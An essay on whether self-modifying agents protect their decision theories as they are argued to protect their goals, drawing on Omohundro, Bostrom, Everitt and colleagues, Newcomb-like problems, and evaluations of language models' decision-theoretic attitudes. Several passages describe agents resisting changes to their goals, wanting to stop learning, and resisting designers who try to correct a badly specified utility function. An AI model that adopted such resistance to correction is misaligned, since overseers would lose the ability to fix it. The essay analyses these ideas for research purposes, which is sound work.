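An agent that replaces its decision theory may still protect its goals, and most writers on advanced AI expect it to. Their argument is about how an agent evaluates changes to itself, so it might apply equally well to changing its decision theory.

### The argument about goals

The argument that Omohundro and Bostrom give for goal-content integrity has three premises and a conclusion:

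1. A goal-directed agent judges a change to itself as it judges any other act, by how well its present goals would fare afterwards.
2. If its final goals changed, its future self would pursue the new ones.
3. A future self with other goals would usually do less for the present goals than one that still had them.
4. So the agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals.

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it used to want. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) has a milder example, in which a chess robot resists a change that would make it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

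Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals. An agent will drop an intermediate goal as soon as it learns of a better route to the final one. He also thinks preserving final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent that can copy itself or switch bodies need not mind losing a particular body, as long as something continues to pursue its goals.

### When the argument holds

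Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it selects the policy that will make its next choice. (Selecting its present policy again amounts to leaving itself alone.) They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to come from | Attitude to rewriting itself |
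| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present policy or the new one | Wants goals that are easier to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy, whatever it installs | Indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it installs | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to give the maximum score whatever happens. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because its future self will then count every situation as perfect, while a realistic agent does not, because it foresees that its future self would have no reason to win at chess.

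The realistic agent values an act together with a successor policy as follows, where u is its present utility function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later utility:

value of (act, successor) = expected value of [u now + γ × later u if the successor makes the choices]

According to the theorem, if an agent's first policy is the best one by this measure, every policy it later installs will choose acts that are just as good, by the original measure, as those the first policy would have chosen. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would choose a worse act after some possible observation. The successor does no better than the present policy after any other observation, and the agent gives every observation a positive probability. The successor's expected value is therefore lower, so the agent does not install it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

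Bill Hibbard proved an earlier result of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that rewrites itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that restriction, so their agent may change its code whenever the change doesn't affect the value of its choices, for example to run faster. A successor may also have terrible plans for situations that will arise only if the agent does something it won't do.

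The theorem requires the agent to foresee the effects of rewriting itself and to judge them by its present goals. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor the probabilities of its observations depend on which policy it has installed. Everitt and colleagues call this last assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are protected from the environment.

The condition that every successor has the same chance of making each observation fails when a predictor reads the agent's code. An example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor scans the agent after the rewrite. Whether the successor sees the million dollars or an empty box, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If every successor had the same chance of seeing the million, the agent should therefore install one that always takes both. But a successor that always leaves the $1,000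 behind has a 99 per cent chance of seeing the million, while one that always takes it has a 1 per cent chance. The proof leaves out this difference because it compares successors one observation at a time.

### Putting "decision theory" in place of "goals"

Everitt and colleagues proved their theorem for changes of policy in general, and for realistic agents they treat a change of goals as a special case. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation, so adopting a new decision theory is also a change of policy. The theorem therefore applies to an agent's way of choosing as well as its goals, wherever its conditions hold. Where they don't, we can check whether the argument for preserving goals extends to decision theories by replacing "goals" with "decision theory" in each premise.

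The first premise still holds because an agent ranks its possible successors by its present decision theory. The argument about goals already relied on this, since the agent used its decision theory to work out which successor would best serve its goals.

The second premise holds too, because an agent that has installed a new decision theory will choose by it.

The third premise becomes the claim that a successor with a different decision theory would usually do worse, by the present theory's ranking, than one that kept the present theory. This is partly true, because when the two theories disagree about a problem, the successor will choose an act that the present theory ranks lower. But having that successor can also affect, or be evidence about, what other agents do, and this may count in its favour under the present theory. A CDT agent therefore has to weigh the loss from the successor's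 choices against any gain from its effect on other agents. In each row below, the agent considers a successor that would give up 1,000 dollars that CDT recommends taking.

| Situation | Cost of the successor's choice, by CDT | Benefit of having the successor, by CDT | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking lesion, successor abstains | 1,000 | 0 | Keep CDT's choice |
| Newcomb's problem, scan before the rewrite | 1,000 | 0 | Keep CDT's choice |
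| Newcomb's problem, scan after the rewrite, predictor right 50.04 per cent of the time | 1,000 | 800 | Keep CDT's choice |
| Newcomb's problem, scan after the rewrite, predictor right 99 per cent of the time | 1,000 | 980,000 | Replace it |

The benefit in the last two rows is the million multiplied by how much the rewrite raises the chance of getting it. With the 99 per cent predictor, that chance rises from 0.01 to 0.99.

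A CDT agent therefore keeps its decision theory unless rewriting it would change others' behaviour enough to make up for the resulting choices that CDT ranks lower. An EDT agent makes the same comparison, but counts what the rewrite is evidence for instead of what it causes.

Even when an agent would protect its decision theory, it usually has less reason to do so than to protect its goals. If someone changed a paperclip-making agent's goal to making staples, it would spend every day working toward something it does not now value. Replacing its CDT with EDT would leave it making paperclips in the same way, and would change its choices only in problems where its act is evidence about something it does not cause. An agent that expected to meet only one such problem, with 1,000 dollars at stake, would pay at most 1,000 dollars to prevent the change.

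In the retro blackmail problem, the CDT agent would pay up to $49 million to stop someone from committing it to refuse the blackmail. That is as strong a defence as anyone expects an agent to make of its goals.

### Whether a decision theory is one of the agent's values

The argument about goals would apply more directly if an agent's decision theory were part of what it values. One reason to think it is part is that agents with different theories can still disagree when they know the same things. In a prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent and an EDT agent can each know that its exact copy will choose as it does, but the CDT agent gives this fact no weight and the EDT agent gives it a great deal. When two agents agree about everything that will happen and still choose differently, we normally say that they want different things.

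Gary Drescher, a computer scientist whom Arbital cites, observes that raising your hand today settles whether the state of the universe a billion years ago would lead to your raising it now. A CDT agent can accept this and still see no reason to consider the distant past when deciding whether to raise its hand. On this reading, CDT agents care about what they cause, while EDT agents also care about what their choices indicate.

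Such a difference is easy to turn into a difference of goals. An EDT agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, just as a CDT agent does, if it wanted its choice to add as much money as possible to what it would otherwise have got from the boxes in front of it, rather than wanting money as such. Everitt and colleagues show that, at least for agents that cannot modify themselves, any policy is optimal for a utility function that takes its maximum value when the latest act agrees with the policy and zero when it does not.

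Being able to describe a decision theory as a goal does not make it one, because we can describe blunders as goals too. If a bug prevents a chess program from ever castling, we could describe the program as placing a high value on not castling. We would still call it a bug, and expect a program whose goal is to win to remove it.

CDT and EDT agents also may not want different things. If both want money, they will agree about which of two complete histories of the world is better, including histories where the million was in the box from the start. This fits James Joyce's view that decision theories do not compete as theories of value.

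An EDT agent that cooperates with its copy does not necessarily have more concern for others. A selfish EDT agent defects against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to its own. A CDT agent that cares about both players' winnings cooperates even with that stranger, as long as cooperating raises their total.

### Whether it is a mistake about the world

On a contrary reading, the CDT agent is mistaken about something, and a better-informed agent would stop using CDT. Arbital argues for this. An agent considers several acts before it decides, but performs only one. We can check what it believes about the act it performs, but not what it believes would have followed from the others, since they never happen.

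Suppose two-thirds of people take one box, and a CDT agent that does not yet know its own decision therefore assigns a probability of 2/3 to the million being there. It calculates that taking both boxes is worth about $667,667 (2/3 × $1,000,000 + $1,000). It then takes both and almost always gets $1,000. Arbital concludes that CDT's calculation is objectively false about the only act whose result we can observe.

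Arbital also has a version of the two-calculator argument. If we have to imagine that 91 is prime, we should at least imagine that it is prime every time it comes up. Likewise, if we imagine that the agent's procedure gives a certain output, we should imagine that it gives that output every time it runs.

A causal decision theorist has answers to both points. The agent can notice that it is about to take both boxes and correct its forecast, which in Newcomb's problem leaves its choice unchanged. Arbital objects that in problems like Death in Damascus, an agent that keeps updating its forecast will keep switching between its options. An agent that can randomise can always reach a stable answer, but according to Arbital its estimate of its prospects is then wrong again. This is a difficulty for causal decision theory, but it does not give the agent a reason to take one box.

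As for the number 91, the causal decision theorist can reply that she is imagining a change in one physical event and has no view about what the procedure would output elsewhere. Arbital mentions this reply. It also defends logical decision theory by arguing that no alternative worlds exist for a counterfactual to describe correctly or incorrectly, so we may choose whichever rule for imagining them works best. But if no such worlds exist, the causal rule cannot misdescribe them either, so this defence also protects CDT.

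So if CDT is a mistake, more information about the world wouldn't correct it. An agent with a false belief about gravity will make bad predictions and revise the belief, but a CDT agent can predict its own disappointing results perfectly and keep choosing the same way. In this respect its decision theory behaves like a value, even though the agent wants exactly what agents with other decision theories want.

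The comparison with values also helps explain why a CDT agent rewrites itself. The considerations it counts in favour of an act change over time, and rewriting itself at 7:00 prevents any further change. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that learn their goals. If learning changes the utility function that an agent uses to judge the future, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, so that its later selves keep pursuing what it wants now. A CDT agent that replaces CDT likewise preserves the way it evaluates the future at the moment of the rewrite.

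### When an agent would trade its goals away

So far it may seem that agents hold on to goals and bargain only with decision theories. But the third premise of the original argument said "usually", and Bostrom lists four kinds of situation where an agent might alter its own final goals:

- Other agents can see its goals and respond to them. An agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify the change.
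- Others have preferences about its goals, which it may have reason to satisfy or frustrate.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
- Some part of its utility function takes up a lot of storage and will probably never affect a choice, so deleting that part saves resources.

Omohundro's talk includes a case of the first kind, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent could add a taste for retribution to its utility function and reveal the change to a potential attacker. Punishing the attacker might set back the agent's old goals, but if the new taste deters the attack, the agent never has to punish. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes more desperate bargains. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to take on the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep only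 some of its original goals than be destroyed.

We can also build a version of Newcomb's problem that rewards an agent for having certain goals. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and has enough wire for 1,000. A perfectly reliable predictor will examine it at 8:00 and give it wire for a million more items if she finds that it values staples as much as paperclips. An agent with both goals would divide its wire equally between them. The agent will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its present goal, but 500,500 paperclips and as many staples if it adopts both goals at 7:00. The change is therefore much better by its present goal, even though that goal gives no weight to staples.

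Now suppose the predictor examined the agent at 6:00 and forecast what goals it would have after 7:00. A CDT agent keeps its goals, because it treats the amount of wire as fixed, and half of a fixed amount is less than the whole. An EDT agent changes its goals, because doing so is strong evidence that the extra wire is coming. Whether an agent protects its goals can therefore depend on its decision theory. Bostrom notes that an EDT agent might similarly adopt altruistic goals towards distant agents who reason as it does, because this would be evidence that they have done the same.

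He adds that the agent could get an equivalent outcome without changing its goals, by choosing each time as if it had the altruistic ones. The same is true in the case of the predictor with the wire, if she cares only about what the agent makes. The agent could then keep its single goal and install a procedure that turns half of this wire into staples. It would still get its 500,500 paperclips, and it could use any wire it found later for paperclips alone. It has to give up its goal only if the predictor requires the goal itself to change.

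An agent will therefore give up either its goals or its decision theory for a large enough benefit, judged by its present standard. It will usually give up its decision theory first, because a new one can still serve the old goals and because most bargains depend on what an agent does. Changing goals is a greater sacrifice, since an agent with new goals may use all its later opportunities for something its earlier self did not want.

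### Features that do not correct themselves

Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives this name to a feature that can take several values, where an agent with any one of them would, other things being equal, choose to keep it. The standard example is what an agent ultimately wants. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he foresees the killings and does not want them now. An agent that wants paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that made it want something else. Thinking harder would not lead either of them to adopt the other's goals.

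If an AI system has trouble with general relativity, plays poker badly or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, it will probably correct the fault as it improves its general abilities, whatever its goals are. A designer can hope that such faults will disappear without special effort. This hope does not extend to a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, because a system that has the "wrong" value does not regard it as a fault.

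Arbital suggests that the argument for preserving goals also applies to decision theories, and gives Son-of-CDT and updateless decision theory as two examples that each seem consistent under reflection. It cites this as one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied decision theory rather than computer vision.

The examples are well chosen, because agents that start with plain CDT or plain EDT often have reason to replace it. The theories that qualify are those that agents end up with, and only for fair problems. (The phrase "other things being equal" does similar work for goals, since Gandhi might take the pill if that were the only way to prevent a much larger number of killings.)

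These endpoints can differ in more than one way. An agent may count causal effects, evidence or the outputs of its procedure, and it may also keep the time of its rewrite built into its decision theory, as Son-of-CDT does. Arbital notes that an agent's prior probabilities are stable in much the same way, since the agent wants its successors to have the same priors or an updated version of them. An agent that lets tiny probabilities of enormous rewards dominate its choices may therefore continue to do so however much it learns about the world.

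A reader commenting on the entry agreed that these features would not correct themselves, but doubted that designers had to get them right in advance. The reader suggested that designers could build a system that treats its decision theory as temporary and defers to human judgements, including those people would reach on reflection. The reader thought that a system able to defer to people about values would already have the techniques to do so about decision theories.

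Another participant replied that this moves the problem into the system's model of human judgement. Suppose the designers have never considered tiny probabilities of enormous rewards. The system might learn a simple rule that matches human judgements throughout its training, then follow it in a case where people would reject it. The first reader answered that the proposal did not depend on superintelligence and seemed just as good for existing machine learning systems.

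If deference works, an agent could reflect on its decision theory, see no reason to change it, and still let others correct it. But the agent would need a reason to keep deferring, and it would assess that reason with the decision theory it had at the time. Goals raise the same problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a utility function they specified badly.

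## Whether a better decision theory is a better cognitive capability

Most writers who expect an advanced agent to protect its goals also expect it to improve its reasoning. If its decision theory is part of its reasoning, the argument for self-improvement should apply to its decision theory too.

### The argument for cognitive enhancement

Omohundro and Bostrom argue roughly as follows:

1. An agent achieves its goals through its decisions.
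2. Whatever its goals are, it will usually make better decisions if it gets better at predicting, planning and finding means to its ends.
3. So an agent with almost any goals has a reason to improve these skills, as long as the improvement is worth its cost.

Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent an agent from improving itself. An agent that cannot edit its own code might build another system to do the forbidden computation. If its designers gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it would look for a way around that too.

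According to Omohundro, competitors put pressure on faults such as circular preferences only when they are already exploiting them, but an AI system examining its own design could look for every fault that anyone might ever exploit. He expects this process to end in an agent that maximises expected utility. CDT, EDT and FDT are all ways of maximising expected utility, so we still can't tell which decision theory the agent will follow.

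Bostrom adds that the value of better cognition depends on an agent's goals and situation. Incoherent probabilities may not be worth correcting if the agent never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit them. An agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own. An agent may also stop needing some of its intelligence, as when a sea squirt larva settles on a rock and then digests part of its brain. By contrast, an agent with nearly unlimited ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value extra intelligence very highly.

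These limits concern whether an improvement is worth what an agent gives up for it. With decision theories, we first need to know whether a change is an improvement at all. To avoid choosing a theory to judge by, we can consider agents of every starting theory and let each judge the change by its own theory and goals. The change counts as a gain in capability only if none of them would give up anything to avoid it and at least one would give up something to get it. A faster search algorithm normally passes this test.

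### Four things an agent could improve

An agent that chooses by a decision theory needs at least four things, and "improving its decision theory" could mean changing any of them:

- the ability to calculate values and search for options
- a model of the world, including any copies of itself and anyone who predicts it
- a relation that links its acts to outcomes, such as causation or evidence
- a point in time from which it judges its policies

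Better calculation and search mostly pass the test, because an agent that finds an overlooked option or corrects an arithmetic mistake will do better by its own ranking, whichever decision theory produces that ranking. The exceptions occur when other agents respond to its abilities. For example, an agent that becomes quick enough to understand threats can become a target for blackmailers who would otherwise have had no reason to threaten it.

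Another exception concerns an agent's knowledge of itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that met this standard and knew its own source code would therefore know what it was about to do. EDT cannot evaluate an act to which the agent assigns a probability of 0, so more computing power could leave an EDT agent unable to assess its alternatives, unless someone first repaired its formula.

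A better model of the world also mostly passes. If the CDT agent that gains access to its code at 7:00 does not realise that a predictor will scan it at 8:00, it has no reason to rewrite itself, and it loses 979,000 dollars by its own reckoning. Recognising predictors is therefore valuable to CDT agents as well as to EDT and FDT agents.

Learning about a copy that already exists is less useful to a CDT agent. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, an EDT or FDT agent will switch from defecting to cooperating if it learns that the other player is its exact copy. A CDT agent will defect either way, so it has no reason to seek or avoid this information.

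The relation an agent uses between acts and outcomes does not pass the test for a cognitive capability. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem could start counting the correlation between its choice and a scan that took place before it could rewrite itself. EDT and FDT agents already count this correlation and would pay a great deal to keep doing so. A CDT agent would pay up to 1,000 dollars to avoid starting, because it calculates that a one-boxing successor would get 1,000 dollars less than a two-boxing one.

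Whether an agent wants to be bound by a commitment can also depend on when it is asked. In counterfactual mugging, CDT and EDT agents would want to commit before the coin toss to paying $100 on tails. Once they knew the coin had landed tails, each would pay almost $100 to escape the commitment. An FDT agent that selects policies would want to be bound at both times.

| What changes | Example | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
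| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation and search | Finds a better option | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Model of the world | Learns that the other player is an existing copy | Indifferent | Approves | Approves |
| Relation between acts and outcomes | Counts the correlation with an earlier scan | Objects | Already does so | Already does so |
| Point in time | Pays after the coin lands tails | Objects | Objects | Already does so |

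### Whether the model and the relation can be separated

This division assumes that we can separate an agent's model of the world from the relation it uses to link acts to outcomes. The most serious reason to doubt this is that when an agent recognises a copy of itself, it may already be taking a view about what its choice affects.

*Embedded Agency* describes Newcomb-like problems as ones where several pieces of the world are approximately the same shape as the agent. To work out the consequences of an act, the agent must first decide which of those pieces vary with its choice. One idea is to treat exact copies as completely under the agent's "logical control". If the agent does have this control, a CDT agent that ignores it has a poor model of the world, and correcting the model would make it reason much like an FDT agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical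 RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) makes the related claim that CDT and EDT fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem accurately.

Spohn's version of CDT makes this objection more plausible. It favours taking one box if the agent's decision formed early enough to influence the predictor, and whether it did is a question of fact. So some disputes that seem to be about the relation may be about the world, and agents could settle them by learning more.

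But the dispute can continue even after both sides know all the facts. A CDT agent and an EDT agent could watch a copy match its original's choice in a thousand rounds, understand exactly why it does, and still disagree about what the copy would have done if the original had chosen differently.

Someone who believes there are facts about this could say that the CDT agent is wrong about them, so its model is defective. The relation would then be part of the agent's model of the world, but no observation would lead the agent to correct that part.

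### When free information hurts

Learning more seems like the safest kind of improvement. In 1967, the mathematician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent can't expect to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Ahmed and Salow sum up the theorem in *Don't Look Now* as "look before you leap if looking is free".

One of their examples is a bet that wins or loses 1 dollar on a horse race. The agent thinks its horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet has an expected value of zero. Before deciding whether to bet, it can listen to a free tip. It thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse has an 80 per cent chance of winning after a favourable forecast and a 20 per cent chance after an unfavourable one. If the agent listens, it will bet only after a favourable forecast, so it expects to gain 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30 dollars.

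The proof generalises this. With a for an act, e for a possible observation and V(a | e) for the value of the act given that observation:

Σ P(e) × max V(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × V(a | e)

On the left, the agent chooses the best act separately for each observation, while on the right it chooses one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore what it saw and do what it would have done anyway. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. It will do at least as well with a separate tax regime for each American state as with the best single regime for the whole country.

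The proof assumes that each observation has the same probability on both sides. This may not hold if a predictor has anticipated how the agent will respond to what it sees. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account.

If an EDT agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so with the usual prizes and a 99 per cent accurate predictor it would pay up to $979,000 not to look. CDT and FDT agents don't mind looking, because it won't change their choice, which is both boxes for CDT and one box for FDT.

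The same thing happens with the blackmailer whose letters are evidence about a scandal. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent would pay up to $99.6 million for a filter that deleted the letters unread, because it expects to pay the blackmailer if it reads one. CDT and FDT agents would refuse to pay even after reading a letter, so they have no use for the filter.

CDT agents have their own reasons to avoid free information. In another case from the blog post, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put 1 dollar in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and 2 dollars in the white box if she didn't expect it to look. The CDT agent assigns each possibility a probability of one half.

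If the agent looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected it to look, so it will take the black box, which it now values at 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it does not look, it will become confident that the white box contains $2 and take that box, which it now values at 0.5 × $2 = $1. It therefore prefers not to look, although looking would not cause any change in the boxes. EDT and FDT agents also prefer not to look, but for them not looking is worth about $1 more, because they expect to get about $2 if they don't look and $1 if they do.

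Good's theorem can also fail when nobody is predicting the agent. Ahmed and Salow discuss a lottery with tickets numbered from 1 to 100, and payoffs in millions of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C, because D guarantees a million. Suppose they can find out whether the winning number is above 11. If it isn't, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D, so one of their two preferences has to change. In at least one of the choices, they would therefore rather not find out. Expected utility theory forbids this pair of preferences, but rules that give extra weight to risk allow it. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing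 rules for how they should choose.

Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle: an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The agent doesn't need to learn the answer. For example, it might program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of silver and another if it isn't. It could also choose a program that places the same bet either way.

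Their counterexamples do not involve predictors, but the principle helps explain what goes wrong for the EDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Looking inside the opaque box hurts the agent because it will then choose again, using only the probabilities it has at that moment. Looking would do no harm if the agent could program a machine to take one box whatever the opaque box held, and the predictor took the program into account. Whether more knowledge is better for an agent can therefore depend on the point in time from which it judges its policies, and that point in time is one of the parts that failed the test.

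Some writers state the restriction. Bostrom notes that the usual result about information assumes agents are not transparent to one another. Pruss (2026) uses the theorem to compare performing an experiment with not performing it, and explicitly assumes that the case is not like Newcomb's problem.

### What learning by trial and error produces

An agent might avoid these disagreements by learning from its rewards instead of reasoning about them. In an earlier example, an agent that repeated whichever choice had earned the most on average learned to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that a small change to the predictor reverses this result.

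They study value-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the reward it can expect from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries the others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each option, but not which option it will take on a given occasion. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p whichever option the agent then takes. One-boxing earns a reward of 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing earns 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty.

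Suppose the agent currently takes one box 90 per cent of the time. One-boxing then pays 9 on average and two-boxing pays 14, so the agent learns to take both boxes more often. As it does so, the predictor fills the box less often and both averages fall, but two-boxing always pays 5 more. The average reward for the whole policy is:

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box would earn 10 per round. An agent that keeps trying both options can settle only on two-boxing, which earns 5.

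Bell and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, then every act in that policy must be a best act given the policy itself. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Sometimes the agent cannot settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, so an agent that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate never settles on it.

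When the predictor instead foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and trial and error leads to one-boxing as before. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI systems, because someone with a program's source code may know how likely the program is to choose each option without being able to foresee its random draws. In their example, if self-driving cars drove carefully on randomly chosen days, careful driving might look best, because other drivers wouldn't know which days those were. Once other drivers learn that the cars are always careful, they may start to cut them off.

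Exploration can therefore do harm in the same way as free information. An agent that tries both options forever, which we would normally call the better learner, can't settle on one-boxing. An agent that stops trying two-boxing early enough might, and would then earn twice as much.

The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get a high score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected utility. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. If the overseer used EDT to score choices in Newcomb's problem before anyone opened the box, even a CDT agent would take one box, because taking one box would cause it to get a higher score.

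### Evidence from language models

If better reasoners tended to agree on a decision theory, that would be some evidence that the theory is a capability. Researchers can look for this pattern in large language models, because the models vary widely in ability and can answer questions about decision problems.

In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Causal and evidential decision theorists would agree on the answers to its capability questions, such as what CDT recommends in a particular case. They disagree about its attitude questions, such as whether to take one box.

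*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, reports that models more likely to take one box also tended to do better on the dataset's capability questions. They also tended to do better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers.

Later tests had similar results. In June 2025, another LessWrong user found that every model he tried took one box. The post with "thirder" in its title repeated the exercise with models from early 2026 and added the smoking lesion. The models chose to take one box and to smoke. (A "thirder" answers one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability.) FDT recommends this combination, but an agent following a refined version of EDT might also smoke.

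*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 again found that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to EDT. But a high EDT score on these questions is hard to interpret. Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Leaving aside some that did not measure attitudes cleanly, there were 17, and EDT and FDT gave the same answer to 13 of them. One of the 13 resembled a version of the smoking lesion in which FDT and a refined EDT both favour smoking, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking.

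Cooper also identified 16 partly non-EDT responses to the less clean questions. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant checking a machine learning program notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. This counts as a CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT could easily think that no warning was necessary.

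Stated attitudes may also differ from behaviour. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. They sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a similarity of 80 per cent, but never at 100. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

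The models' written reasoning helps to explain this. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, which is how a CDT agent would reason. Other models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They still had to guess what the other player would do if it did not. With payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects, let b be the probability of a match:

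| If the choices are not tied together, the other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects anyway | 2b | 1 | b is above 0.5 |
| Does the opposite | 2b | b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b | b is above 0.75 |

A better model of the other player would show which row applies, but not whether GPT-5.4 mini should use either row, because both treat GPT-5.4 mini's own choice as evidence about the other player's.

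The results also give some reason to be cautious about calling this behaviour a skill. Three models sometimes cooperated when the prompt listed a similarity score as unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that Kundu and colleagues had based on random noise.

The association between capability and EDT counts against the idea that models favour CDT more as they get better at reasoning. It may also help predict what the next model will say, but it doesn't explain why capable models favour EDT. As Kundu and colleagues point out, developers train different models on overlapping data, and a model that has learned more from human writing may simply be better at reproducing the views in it. Human experts also don't fit the pattern, since decision theorists would presumably do very well on the capability questions, yet they most commonly accept CDT.

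Training can also change a model's attitude directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that after reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against its twin, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory, across 1,000 samples. This fits a result of Bell and colleagues, who show that when an agent plays such a game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable only if neither player could gain by changing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection meets that condition. Their theorem is about value-based learners, so it may not cover the method used to train Kimi, but the experiment shows that rewards can push a capable model towards CDT.

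A more informative experiment would apply the test of approval directly. Researchers could take models that favour CDT and models that favour EDT, check that they understood both theories equally well, and ask each which changes to its own reasoning it would accept. If the CDT models accepted EDT for predictions already made, that would be evidence against the division described above.

### Acausal reasoning as a convergent subgoal

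Some people expect advanced agents to converge on acausal reasoning, which means taking account of choices that are correlated with the agent's own but not caused by them. An agent that reasons this way might cooperate with copies of itself, or with distant agents it will never meet. The potential gains are large for many goals, so acausal reasoning looks like a natural addition to Bostrom's list of convergent subgoals.

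Bostrom calls a subgoal convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances" of the agent achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. CDT and EDT agents interpret this phrase differently. An EDT agent thinks cooperating with an existing copy of itself increases the chances of a good outcome, because a good outcome is more likely given that it cooperates. A CDT agent thinks cooperating doesn't increase those chances at all. Acausal reasoning can therefore be convergent for EDT agents with many different final goals without being convergent for CDT agents with the same goals.

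The claim is much easier to defend if it concerns only knowledge of correlations. Agents of all three kinds can use an accurate account of who predicts them, who resembles them and how closely. Even a CDT agent that ignores the correlation between its own choice and what others do can use it to forecast their behavior. The usual exceptions are when the information isn't worth the resources needed to get it, and when even free information leaves the agent worse off.

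To give correlations weight in its choices, an agent needs more than this knowledge. It has a reason to do so if these conditions hold:

- It follows EDT or FDT, or gives one of them enough credence under a rule that weighs theories by what they imply is at stake. If it follows CDT, it must be able to rewrite itself early enough to affect the other agents' information or choices.
- The correlated agents can affect something it values.
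- The correlation is strong enough, and the stakes high enough, to repay the cost of working out who the other agents are and what they will do.
- Other agents respond to what it does or would do, and do not penalise it for reasoning acausally.

These conditions are easiest to satisfy among AI systems that run the same model and can change their own code before they interact. In that setting, agents of all three kinds would approve of a program that cooperates with its copies.

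The conditions are hardest to meet when no signal can reach the correlated agents. A CDT agent will take those correlations into account only if it already gives some weight to another decision theory.
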